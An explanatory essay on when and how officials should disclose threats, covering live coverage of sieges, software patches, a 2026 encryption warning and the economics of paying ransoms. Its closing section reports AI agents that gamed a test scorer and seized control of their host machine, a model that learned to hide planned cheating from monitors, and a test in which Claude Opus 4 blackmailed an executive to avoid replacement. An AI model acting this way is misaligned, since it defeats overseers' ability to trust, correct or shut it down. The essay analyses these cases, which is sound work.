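For storms and epidemics, the standard advice is to speak early, admit what nobody knows yet and tell people what to do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches officials to be first, right and credible, to show empathy and respect, and to give people something to do. In 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, the WHO issued similar guidelines, which recommend announcing an outbreak even while information is incomplete.

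Officials often delay because they fear panic, but sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that panic is rare. After planes hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 87% of the roughly 17,400 people in the towers got out, including 99% of those below the floors that the planes struck. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues found much more helping than selfishness in survivors' accounts of the 2005 London bombings. Survivors may prefer to remember the helping, but research on other disasters points the same way. More often, people lose time checking a warning with friends or other channels before they act on it. (Bank runs are different, because leaving early can be the sensible thing to do.)

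People also need to trust whoever is warning them. Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed residents of Monrovia during Liberia's Ebola epidemic. Those who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions at home or obey restrictions, though they may have differed from other residents in more than their distrust. Confusing messages can cause people to overreact. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, after days of contradictory statements, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 3,500 people, but around 144,000 left.

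### Live television in Mumbai

In November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai, killing 166 people over about 60 hours. Their handlers directed them by phone from Pakistan. Indian channels showed the sieges live, and the handlers watched and told the gunmen what they saw, including the movements of security forces.

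India's Supreme Court considered the intercepted calls in 2012, when it upheld the death sentence of the only gunman police captured. It found that the coverage had made the security forces' work much harder and more dangerous, and rejected the channels' appeal to free speech. But the judges could not establish whether any member of the forces had died or been injured because of the broadcasts.

In March 2015 the Indian government banned cable channels from covering anti-terrorist operations live. Until an operation ends, channels may report only what a designated officer tells them at periodic briefings. Officials can still tell residents which streets to avoid, but the public has to depend on the government's account while the operation lasts. The ban also doesn't cover bystanders with phones. In November 2015 Belgian police could only ask people in Brussels not to post details of ongoing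 raids, and many responded by posting pictures of cats.

Delaying the release of information is easy to justify during a siege, because few residents need to know where the soldiers are and the secret matters for only a few days. But when software is faulty, the people who need protection often need the same information as the attacker.

### What a patch reveals

A researcher who finds a weakness in software usually tells the maker privately and gives it a fixed time, often 90 days, to write a patch (a corrected version) before publishing the details. The patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automated this comparison for five Microsoft programs and produced working attacks within minutes.

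People who delay installing a patch can be worse off than they were before its release. Microsoft patched a weakness in Windows in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry ransomware used that weakness to spread around the world through unpatched computers.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers for weaknesses that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. They found 18, which had been attacked in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The damage need not have risen as much, since many of the later attacks hit computers that already had the patch. Without disclosure, the original victims would have remained exposed and unaware.

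The effect of a patch also depends on what attackers already know. In 2006, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that a patch for a previously secret weakness produced a temporary spike in attacks, while a patch for a weakness that was already public reduced attacks.

### How fast attackers now move

Several organisations track how long attackers take to use a weakness, but they start and end their measurements at different points. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports those of the security company Rapid7. The other two sets of figures come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026).

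| Who measured | Start and end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Release of a patch to first attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and about −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication to the US government's list of exploited weaknesses | Median down from 8.5 days to 5 in its 2026 report |
| VulnCheck | Publication to its own list of exploited weaknesses | Median down from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026 |
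| Zero Day Clock, a website | Discovery to attack | Mean down from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026 |

A negative number means that attacks began before there was a patch. An average of −7 days does not mean that this happened with most weaknesses, since one attacked 30 days before its patch and another attacked 16 days after also average −7. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 weaknesses that attackers first visibly used in 2025 and found attacks on or before the day of publication in only 29% of cases. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23%.

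For that group, silence would have protected nobody, since attackers already had the method. For the rest, the speed of patching matters. Suppose half of the systems that still lack a patch install it every ten days. If an attack starts 63 days after the patch is released, about 1% of systems are still unprotected, but if it starts after five days, 71% are. If half install the patch every two days, the share still unprotected after five days falls to 18%. According to VulnCheck, CISA now recommends patching especially dangerous weaknesses within as little as three days. A company that patches this quickly has less time to check that the patch will not break something.

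AI probably explains only part of the change. Google's average had already fallen by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, before AI tools were much help with attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, concludes that AI did not directly cause most of the breaches the firm investigated in 2025, which still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Of 1,061 weaknesses that researchers found with AI, Garrity (2026) found signs of real attacks on only 14, or 1.3%. That count is weak evidence about the future, because some of the weaknesses were new and because it leaves out attackers who use AI to study patches for weaknesses that people found.

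Garrity's other figure is more worrying. By 21 July 2026, software makers had released patches for only 27 of the 1,611 weaknesses that researchers had found with AI and reported under a 90-day deadline. If researchers publish on schedule, attackers will get a long list of unpatched weaknesses. If they wait, anyone else whose AI finds a weakness could still exploit it in the meantime. Researchers could reasonably extend the deadline for a maker that is working on a patch, and publish early if attacks begin.

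### When announcing a defence deters

Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier used game theory to compare announcing a defence truthfully, keeping it secret and lying about it. In their 2007 model, the attacker knows the defender's aims and options, and the defender generally does best by announcing its defence. They later showed that secrecy or deception can be better when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't, such as how well a defence works.

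The earlier two-site example shows why the answer varies. Splitting the budget reduced the loss at either site to 45, which deterred an attacker whose attack would cost 50. The split deters the attacker only if the attacker knows about it. An attacker who believes both sites are unprotected expects to gain 100 at A and will attack it, so the defender loses 45 by keeping the defence secret.

Now suppose that the defender has spent everything on A, which reduces the loss there to 20, and that an attack costs the attacker 10. An attacker who knows this will attack B and cause a loss of 60. One who does not know will attack A, so secrecy saves the defender 40. Announcing the defences deters an attack if no target is still worth attacking, but otherwise redirects it.

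Secrecy works less well against an attacker who reasons about it. If a defender secretly protects one of two sites, the attacker might guess that it is the more valuable one and attack the other. If a government announces every strong defence it has, its silence about a site suggests that the site is weak.

Lying to the public is a bad idea even when it would fool the attacker, because people who discover the lie may not believe the next warning. Defenders can mislead the attacker with decoy accounts, for instance, without telling residents they are safe when they are not.

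### The encryption warning of December 2026

Most websites and messaging apps rely on two older kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments already planned to replace both because a future quantum computer could break them. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics.

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up this change immediately. AI companies had privately reported discoveries that weakened some encryption in current use, but the agency did not identify the encryption or describe the discoveries. In a joint statement, NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies supported the call the same day.

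The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse also declined to name the affected methods. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030.

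Many people confused the warning with research Anthropic had published on 30 November, which describes a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed that research to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. The secret discoveries are weaknesses in the older encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and plan to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027.

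There are good reasons to warn people before publishing the attack methods. Replacing encryption takes years, and spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later, so organisations may need to start work before the threat is immediate. Withholding the methods also gives them time to make the change before criminals can copy the attack. But that time may be short, because two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too.

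The protective advice also revealed part of the secret. On the day of the warning, the cryptographer Valsorda noted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the NSA had told operators to look for certain elliptic curves but not for RSA. From this and other details, he inferred that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not state this, and that the listed methods are not among those the US government approves for the networks in question. Still, the advice gave a rival with a capable AI model a good idea of where to look.

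The NSA could have hidden this by telling everyone to replace all older encryption at once. But then operators would not have known which systems to fix first, or that larger RSA keys could work as a stopgap. Officials who give useful advice about a hidden weakness should assume that experts will work out roughly where it is, and withhold only the details that would still be hard to reconstruct.

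The warning was also confusing because it had different messages for different audiences. Valsorda thought the NSA had meant its urgent advice for specialists and the joint statement for the general public. But both groups could read both messages, and to many people "immediately accelerate" and "no immediate threat" looked contradictory. Officials could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining in one sentence that the attack was difficult but repairs would take a long time.

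### Splitting the message

A warning contains at least three kinds of information, which can be released separately. These are protective action (what people should do), evidence that the danger is real, and methods and gaps (details that would help someone carry out the attack or find an unprotected place). The table suggests when to release each.

| Part of the message | Siege | Software weakness | Weak encryption |
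|---|---|---|---|
| **Protective action** | At once: stay indoors and avoid these streets | When the patch is ready: install it | At once: replace these methods, in this order |
| **Evidence** | At regular briefings: the district and the number of casualties | With the patch: whether attacks have begun | Within days: confirmation by independent experts |
| **Methods and gaps** | After the siege: where the troops were | After most systems have the patch: working attack code | On a fixed date, after the most important systems have changed: the mathematics |

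Officials can then prepare the warning in five steps:

1. Sort every sentence of the draft into one of the three parts. If a sentence belongs to two, try to rewrite it. "Do not use the east entrance" protects people without revealing that its camera is broken.
2. For each part, decide who could use it for protection and what the opponent would learn. Release it when the first matters more. If attackers already know something, there is little reason to withhold it from their victims.
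3. Brief the people who must act first, such as the hospitals at risk or the companies whose updates protect millions of others.
4. Tell everyone else what to do, how sure officials are, what they are withholding and why. Hugging Face published its notice of the July 2026 intrusion within days, before it knew who was responsible.
5. Set a date for full disclosure, and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a leak or the first attacks.

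The list in the third step has to be short. If 20 organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking the secret in any week, there is an 80% chance of a leak within four weeks. With five organisations, the chance is 33%. In the encryption case, the press identified the companies behind the discoveries about a day after the warning. The Financial Times named them on 3 December, two days before they confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). A full public statement should therefore be ready before the first private briefing.

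A short list can also leave out someone important. In 2017, researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses in computer processors, and chip and software makers worked on repairs in secret for months. They planned to announce the weaknesses on 9 January 2018, but observers noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and the news came out six days early. Intel had not told the US government's cyber response team, which learned of the weaknesses from the public disclosure.

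Sometimes officials cannot warn the public without also giving the attacker useful information. If a water company's only defence against poisoning is a sensor that has failed, advice to boil or avoid the water may reveal the failure. When people's lives depend on the advice, officials should give it anyway and use guards or temporary tests in place of the sensor.

### When secrecy protects officials

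Secrecy also protects officials who have made mistakes or have something to hide. Soghoian (2026) makes this criticism of the encryption warning in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He argues that the experts who could explain the problem have had to keep quiet, leaving everyone else to work from hints. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, did not name the affected methods in its 3 December statement. Soghoian fears that the resulting panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take down important systems.

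Rumours did spread quickly. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), confirmed that officials had briefed the company and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. Within hours of the warning, coins moved to newer addresses from four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years, though nobody has shown that the warning was the reason. Security experts were meanwhile urging calm, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

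A more serious suspicion is that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and used them for spying. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, bases this theory partly on the agency's 2015 list of methods for top-secret data, which left out the 256-bit curves. This is speculation, and an agency might prefer larger keys for its most important secrets simply as a safety margin. But outsiders cannot check, and there is a precedent. The WannaCry ransomware spread with a tool that the NSA had built and reportedly used for years before telling Microsoft about the weakness.

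The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the weaknesses it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

Limits on secrecy would answer much of this objection without giving attackers the method. Officials could record their reasons for withholding something and immediately show the evidence to independent cryptographers and a legislative committee. Those reviewers could publish whether the danger is real and whether the advice matches it, and could investigate when the government first knew. Outside cryptographers checked Anthropic's lattice papers in a similar way, but they could discuss the papers openly afterwards. For the secret discoveries, the companies' statement of 5 December gave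 no date for publishing the methods. Setting a date would make it harder to extend the secrecy indefinitely, especially if officials had to explain each extension in public.

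## Answering ransom demands and other threats

Some attackers demand money, the release of prisoners or a change of policy. Plans for passive hazards such as floods do not need rules for when to give in, because there are no demands to meet. With a strategic adversary, the response to one demand affects the next attack, because both that attacker and others learn what a threat can achieve.

### Why extortion survives most refusals

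Suppose a ransomware attack will cost a company 300 if it refuses to pay, and the gang demands 100. If the gang keeps its word, paying saves the company 200. If each attack costs the gang 10, the gang makes a profit as long as more than one victim in ten pays.

The business can therefore stay profitable even when far fewer victims pay. Among clients of Coveware by Veeam, a company that helps victims deal with extortion, the share who paid fell from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. At those rates, the gang in the example would have made an average profit of 67 per attack in 2019 and 14 in 2025. It could make up the difference by attacking about five times as often.

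Paying also harms people who have no say in the decision. Suppose the gang spends a tenth of the 100 it receives on one more attack. If that victim has a 24% chance of paying 100 and otherwise loses 300, the expected loss is 252, more than the first company saved by paying.

The gang CL0P shows how attackers can make up for victims who refuse to pay. It finds a weakness in software that many organisations use to transfer or store files, steals data from as many of them as possible, and demands money from each. The table uses estimates from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and the numbers of payers were calculated from those estimates.

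| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Approximate number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Nearly 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | Unknown |

The share of victims who paid after MOVEit was about a tenth of the share who paid after Accellion, but the number who paid was probably higher. CL0P seems to have had less success after that. In 2025 it stole sensitive data through Oracle's business software, and few victims replied to it, although most could not tell what it had taken and should have been under strong pressure.

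Coveware expects gangs to go back to encrypting files, which gives victims a stronger reason to pay than data theft does. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that groups that encrypt already accounted for a disproportionate share of paid cases in early 2026. Victims' refusal to pay over stolen data may have made data theft less profitable while encouraging gangs to use encryption, which is more disruptive.

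### A promise that is hard to keep

A non-concession policy is a promise made in advance not to pay or yield to anyone who makes threats. If attackers believe it, those who want money have no reason to attack, and the promise costs nothing. But if an attack comes anyway, the company in the example loses 200 more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Attackers can work this out too, so they may not believe the promise.

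The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem in 1977, using floods as an example. A government may want to discourage people from building on a flood plain by refusing to protect it. Once the houses are there, though, it will probably build levees, and people who expect this will build there anyway.

In American hostage crises, harm has followed both refusals and concessions. Jenkins (2018), in the RAND study *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the policy to March 1973, when Palestinian gunmen took diplomats hostage in Sudan. President Nixon publicly refused to give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Some went free, but kidnappers took others during the same period.

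Organisations can try to make their promise more believable by changing what they are allowed to do or what they would lose by refusing.

| Method | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A law against paying | Managers face penalties if they pay | Victims pay secretly, or officials make exceptions when lives are at risk |
| Insurance that covers repairs but not ransoms | The company has to pay any ransom itself | Paying may still be cheaper than refusing |
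| Backups | Restoring the files costs less than paying | Attackers destroy the backups or threaten to publish stolen data |

Backups are the most reliable of these because they do not depend on anyone's resolve. If they reduce the company's loss from 300 to 80, refusing is cheaper than paying 100, whatever the company has promised. But they do not make stolen data secret again, and *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) found that attackers had stolen data in 76% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026.

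Victims who pay to keep stolen data secret cannot check that they got what they paid for. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police who took down the LockBit gang in 2024 found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 criminals stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid a ransom, but another group turned out to have samples of the data, so Klue's customers still faced extortion. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a leak of a gang's internal chats, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases private.

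If paying 100 prevents a loss of 300 with probability $p$, paying is worthwhile only when $p$ is above a third. The gangs' dishonesty lowers $p$, so victims can refuse more easily and their promises to refuse are more believable.

Insurance can have the opposite effect. If an insurer covers 90 of the ransom but none of the other losses, the company pays only 10, and paying makes sense even if there is just a 4% chance that the gang will keep its word. In 2023 a gang called HardBit asked victims how much insurance they had so that it could set its demand to match. Trent (2026) argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that insurance and recovery services help to keep extortion going. But an insurer can also require tested backups before it sells a policy, which makes refusing to pay easier.

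The 2023 attacks on two casino companies, Caesars and MGM, are poor evidence that paying a ransom is cheaper than refusing, though Coveware by Veeam reports that some executives draw that conclusion. Company boards often hear about the attacks, which came within days of each other. Caesars reportedly paid $15 million, while MGM refused and lost an estimated $100 million. But Caesars' casinos kept operating normally, while the attack on MGM disrupted many of its systems, so MGM might have lost much of that money even if it had paid.

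### Evidence from kidnappings

Kidnappers have been making demands for much longer than ransomware gangs, so there is more research on how they respond to concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. They used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnappings and relate them to the terrorists' earlier successes in negotiations. Depending on the group of countries, those successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period 1978–2013.

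In a study of 1,448 hostage events in 125 countries, Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) also found that terrorist activity increases when governments negotiate more often. A 10% increase in the rate of negotiation, for example from 20% to 22% of cases, was associated with about 7% more terrorist activity. Because negotiations do not always end in a concession, this is less direct evidence about paying.

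Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. One database lists 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The American cases went from 78 in the 1970s to 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, so there was no lasting fall after Nixon's statement. Kidnappers may not know about the policy or believe it, or they may want publicity more than money. Many take whoever is available. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens terrorists kidnap.

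Neither side's figures settle the question. There are more Americans than Germans in many dangerous places, and Brandt and colleagues argue that the American total might have been even higher without the policy. But the groups they compare differ in more than policy. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa, for example, found more Europeans than Americans within reach. The policies also differed less than their labels suggest. Kidnappers of Americans won concessions from somebody in 10.7% of cases in 2001–2013, compared with 23.8% of cases involving citizens of countries that reportedly pay.

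Both findings may be right. Ransoms can fund more kidnappings overall, even if one country's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens. That country then suffers most of the harm from refusing, while many others share the benefit. A study that Jenkins cites found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries, although hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference.

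Concessions can also affect what kidnappers ask for and whom they target. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 the next year for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Argentina's government refused such demands, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. The companies paid, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

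Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. One possible reason is that police action can make attacks unprofitable. In the ransomware example, if it raised the cost of an attack from 10 to 30, gangs would need more than 30% of victims to pay, so a payment rate of 24% would no longer be enough.

### How many ransomware victims pay

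Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely, partly because they cover different groups. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports figures from GuidePoint, a security company, and Trent reports Verizon's. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of victims.

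| Who measured | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients | 36% in the second quarter of 2024, 19% two years later |
| Chainalysis | Victims of attacks it tracks | 79% in 2022, 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025 |
| GuidePoint | 29 clients in the third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21%, down from 50% of 18 clients a year earlier |
| Verizon | Organisations hit by ransomware, 2026 report | 31% |
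| Sophos | Survey respondents whose data attackers encrypted, 2026 report | 48% |

Sophos counts only victims whose data was encrypted, who have the strongest reason to pay. On average, about half of them have paid over the past four years. Coveware also counts victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, and only 15% of those paid in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the fall in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect a change in the kind of attack rather than victims becoming more determined to refuse. Coveware's payment rate also rose slightly in the third quarter. GuidePoint's figure is based on only about six clients who paid.

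The total that gangs receive has barely fallen. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach about $900 million as it found more, compared with $892 million in 2024. In 2025, the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half, and the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. If the claims and payment rates are both right, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025, but larger payments offset the drop.

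Gangs' claims are not very reliable, because gangs can exaggerate to look more dangerous. Still, the number of attacks does not seem to be falling. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 and a rise in the number of active gangs.

### Banning payments or making victims report them

In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before they paid. Australia took a milder approach. Since May 2025, businesses there with a turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. This gives the government better information while still allowing victims to buy back their files.

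Some American states already restrict ransom payments by public bodies. In 2021, North Carolina banned state agencies and local governments from paying or negotiating. Florida banned payments in 2022. Since 2025, a local government in Ohio may pay only if its elected council approves the payment and explains why it is in the community's interest. This makes officials answerable for the decision, but a public vote also shows the attacker how close the council is to giving in.

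Banning public bodies from paying ransoms may do little to reduce attacks overall. Suppose a fifth of victims are public bodies, 24% of all victims pay, and public bodies pay as often as the rest. If the ban works perfectly, the share of all victims who pay falls to about 19%, still enough for a gang that needs 10% to pay. A gang that chooses its victims carefully would switch to private companies, as the Argentine guerrillas did. One that attacks any computer with a certain weakness would keep hitting public bodies too, until it learned to skip them.

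There is no good evidence on whether gangs have moved away from North Carolina or Florida. Each state has too few publicly known attacks on local governments for a reliable before-and-after comparison, and attacks have increased in many other places. A fair test would need complete records from both states and from similar states without a ban. Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments in its survey paid, the highest share of any sector. This makes the sector attractive in general, and a foreign gang may not know which states forbid payment.

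Attackers have adapted to payment laws in other ways. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, which meant that paying it could be illegal. The gang began changing the names of its ransomware, and later used another gang's ransomware, so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. Victims may also hide payments, and so may the firms they hire. In 2019 ProPublica reported that two American data recovery firms had often paid ransoms while telling clients that they recovered the data with their own technology. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins.

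The hardest cases involve danger to life. If a hospital cannot treat patients without its files, few governments would want to prosecute its managers for paying. But if hospitals were exempt from the ban, gangs would know which victims can still pay. A government could avoid this by keeping hospitals under the ban and helping them recover with spare equipment, specialists and money for temporary staff.

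### Lessons from financial rescues

Helping hospitals in this way creates moral hazard, because a hospital that expects help may spend less on security. Governments face the same problem with banks. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter studied German banks from 1995 to 2006 and used local politics to separate the effect of expecting a rescue from other causes of risk. A large increase in the expectation of a rescue raised a bank's chance of getting into serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%.

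Refusing to rescue a bank can do even more damage. In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, which may have led lenders to expect similar help for others. In September the authorities let Lehman Brothers fail. A large investment fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and people rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. Within days, the government guaranteed those funds and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Lehman's failure may have discouraged other banks from taking risks, but they also learned from these rescues that the government would step in when the danger was great enough.

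Governments can reduce moral hazard by choosing whom to protect. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, American authorities protected all its depositors, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000, but not its shareholders, and its managers lost their jobs. This approach gives a bank's owners less reason to take risks in the hope of a rescue, although large depositors also have less reason to check whether a bank is safe.

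A ransom cannot be divided in this way, because the attacker receives it. Paying for a hospital's recovery, by contrast, helps the victim without giving money to the attacker. The government could also make tested backups a condition of this help, much as banks must accept supervision to be insured. It would still have to decide what to do about a hospital that ignored the condition, since the patients would need treatment anyway.

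### Extortion with AI and agents that want no money

People who use AI for extortion mostly want money, so the earlier calculations apply to them, but AI may make their attacks cheaper. If the cost of an attack falls from 10 to 1, the gang needs only one victim in a hundred to pay, and even MOVEit's 2.5% payment rate would be enough. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. According to Hinton, GuidePoint now thinks insurers and others should revise risk models that depend on how much effort an attack takes.

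An AI agent that acts without instructions may not seek money or make any demand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so there was no ransom to refuse. But what developers reward during training can still affect how later agents behave.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, copied the original and received a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time that way, which also earned a reward.

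OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack. It says that rewarding the behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did later. This suggests a parallel with ransom payments, since in both cases success makes a method more likely to be used again. The parallel is an inference, and OpenAI's evidence does not show how much of the July attack was due to these rewards.

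Unlike a gang, which attacks because it expects to be paid, a model can change its behaviour through training without expecting anything, which is closer to blind adaptation. Rewards also cannot explain why a model first tried to cheat, because nobody had yet rewarded it for doing so. And withholding a reward does not necessarily stop an attack that is already under way. The July agents misjudged the scorer and kept going for no gain, like kidnappers who do not know that a government refuses to pay.

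Developers can still avoid rewarding agents for breaking limits. They can cancel the score, discard the result even if it is useful, and keep the attempt out of later training data. This wastes expensive computing time and works only if they notice the cheating. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. Such rewards give an agent an alternative to cheating, but they could teach it to give up on tasks that are merely difficult.

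Punishing the cheating that developers detect can teach a model to hide it. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing its plans. Developers therefore need some checks that they do not use in training, to tell whether the model has stopped cheating or has only become better at hiding it.

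An AI agent could also make a threat itself. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models managed email for a fictional company. The models learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure does not show how often agents would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

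Here the concession would be to leave the agent running, and the company might be tempted to agree if it depended on the agent for important work. The company can make refusal easier by keeping a replacement ready and limiting in advance which private messages the agent can read. But it then has to maintain a second system, and an agent that sees fewer emails will be less useful.
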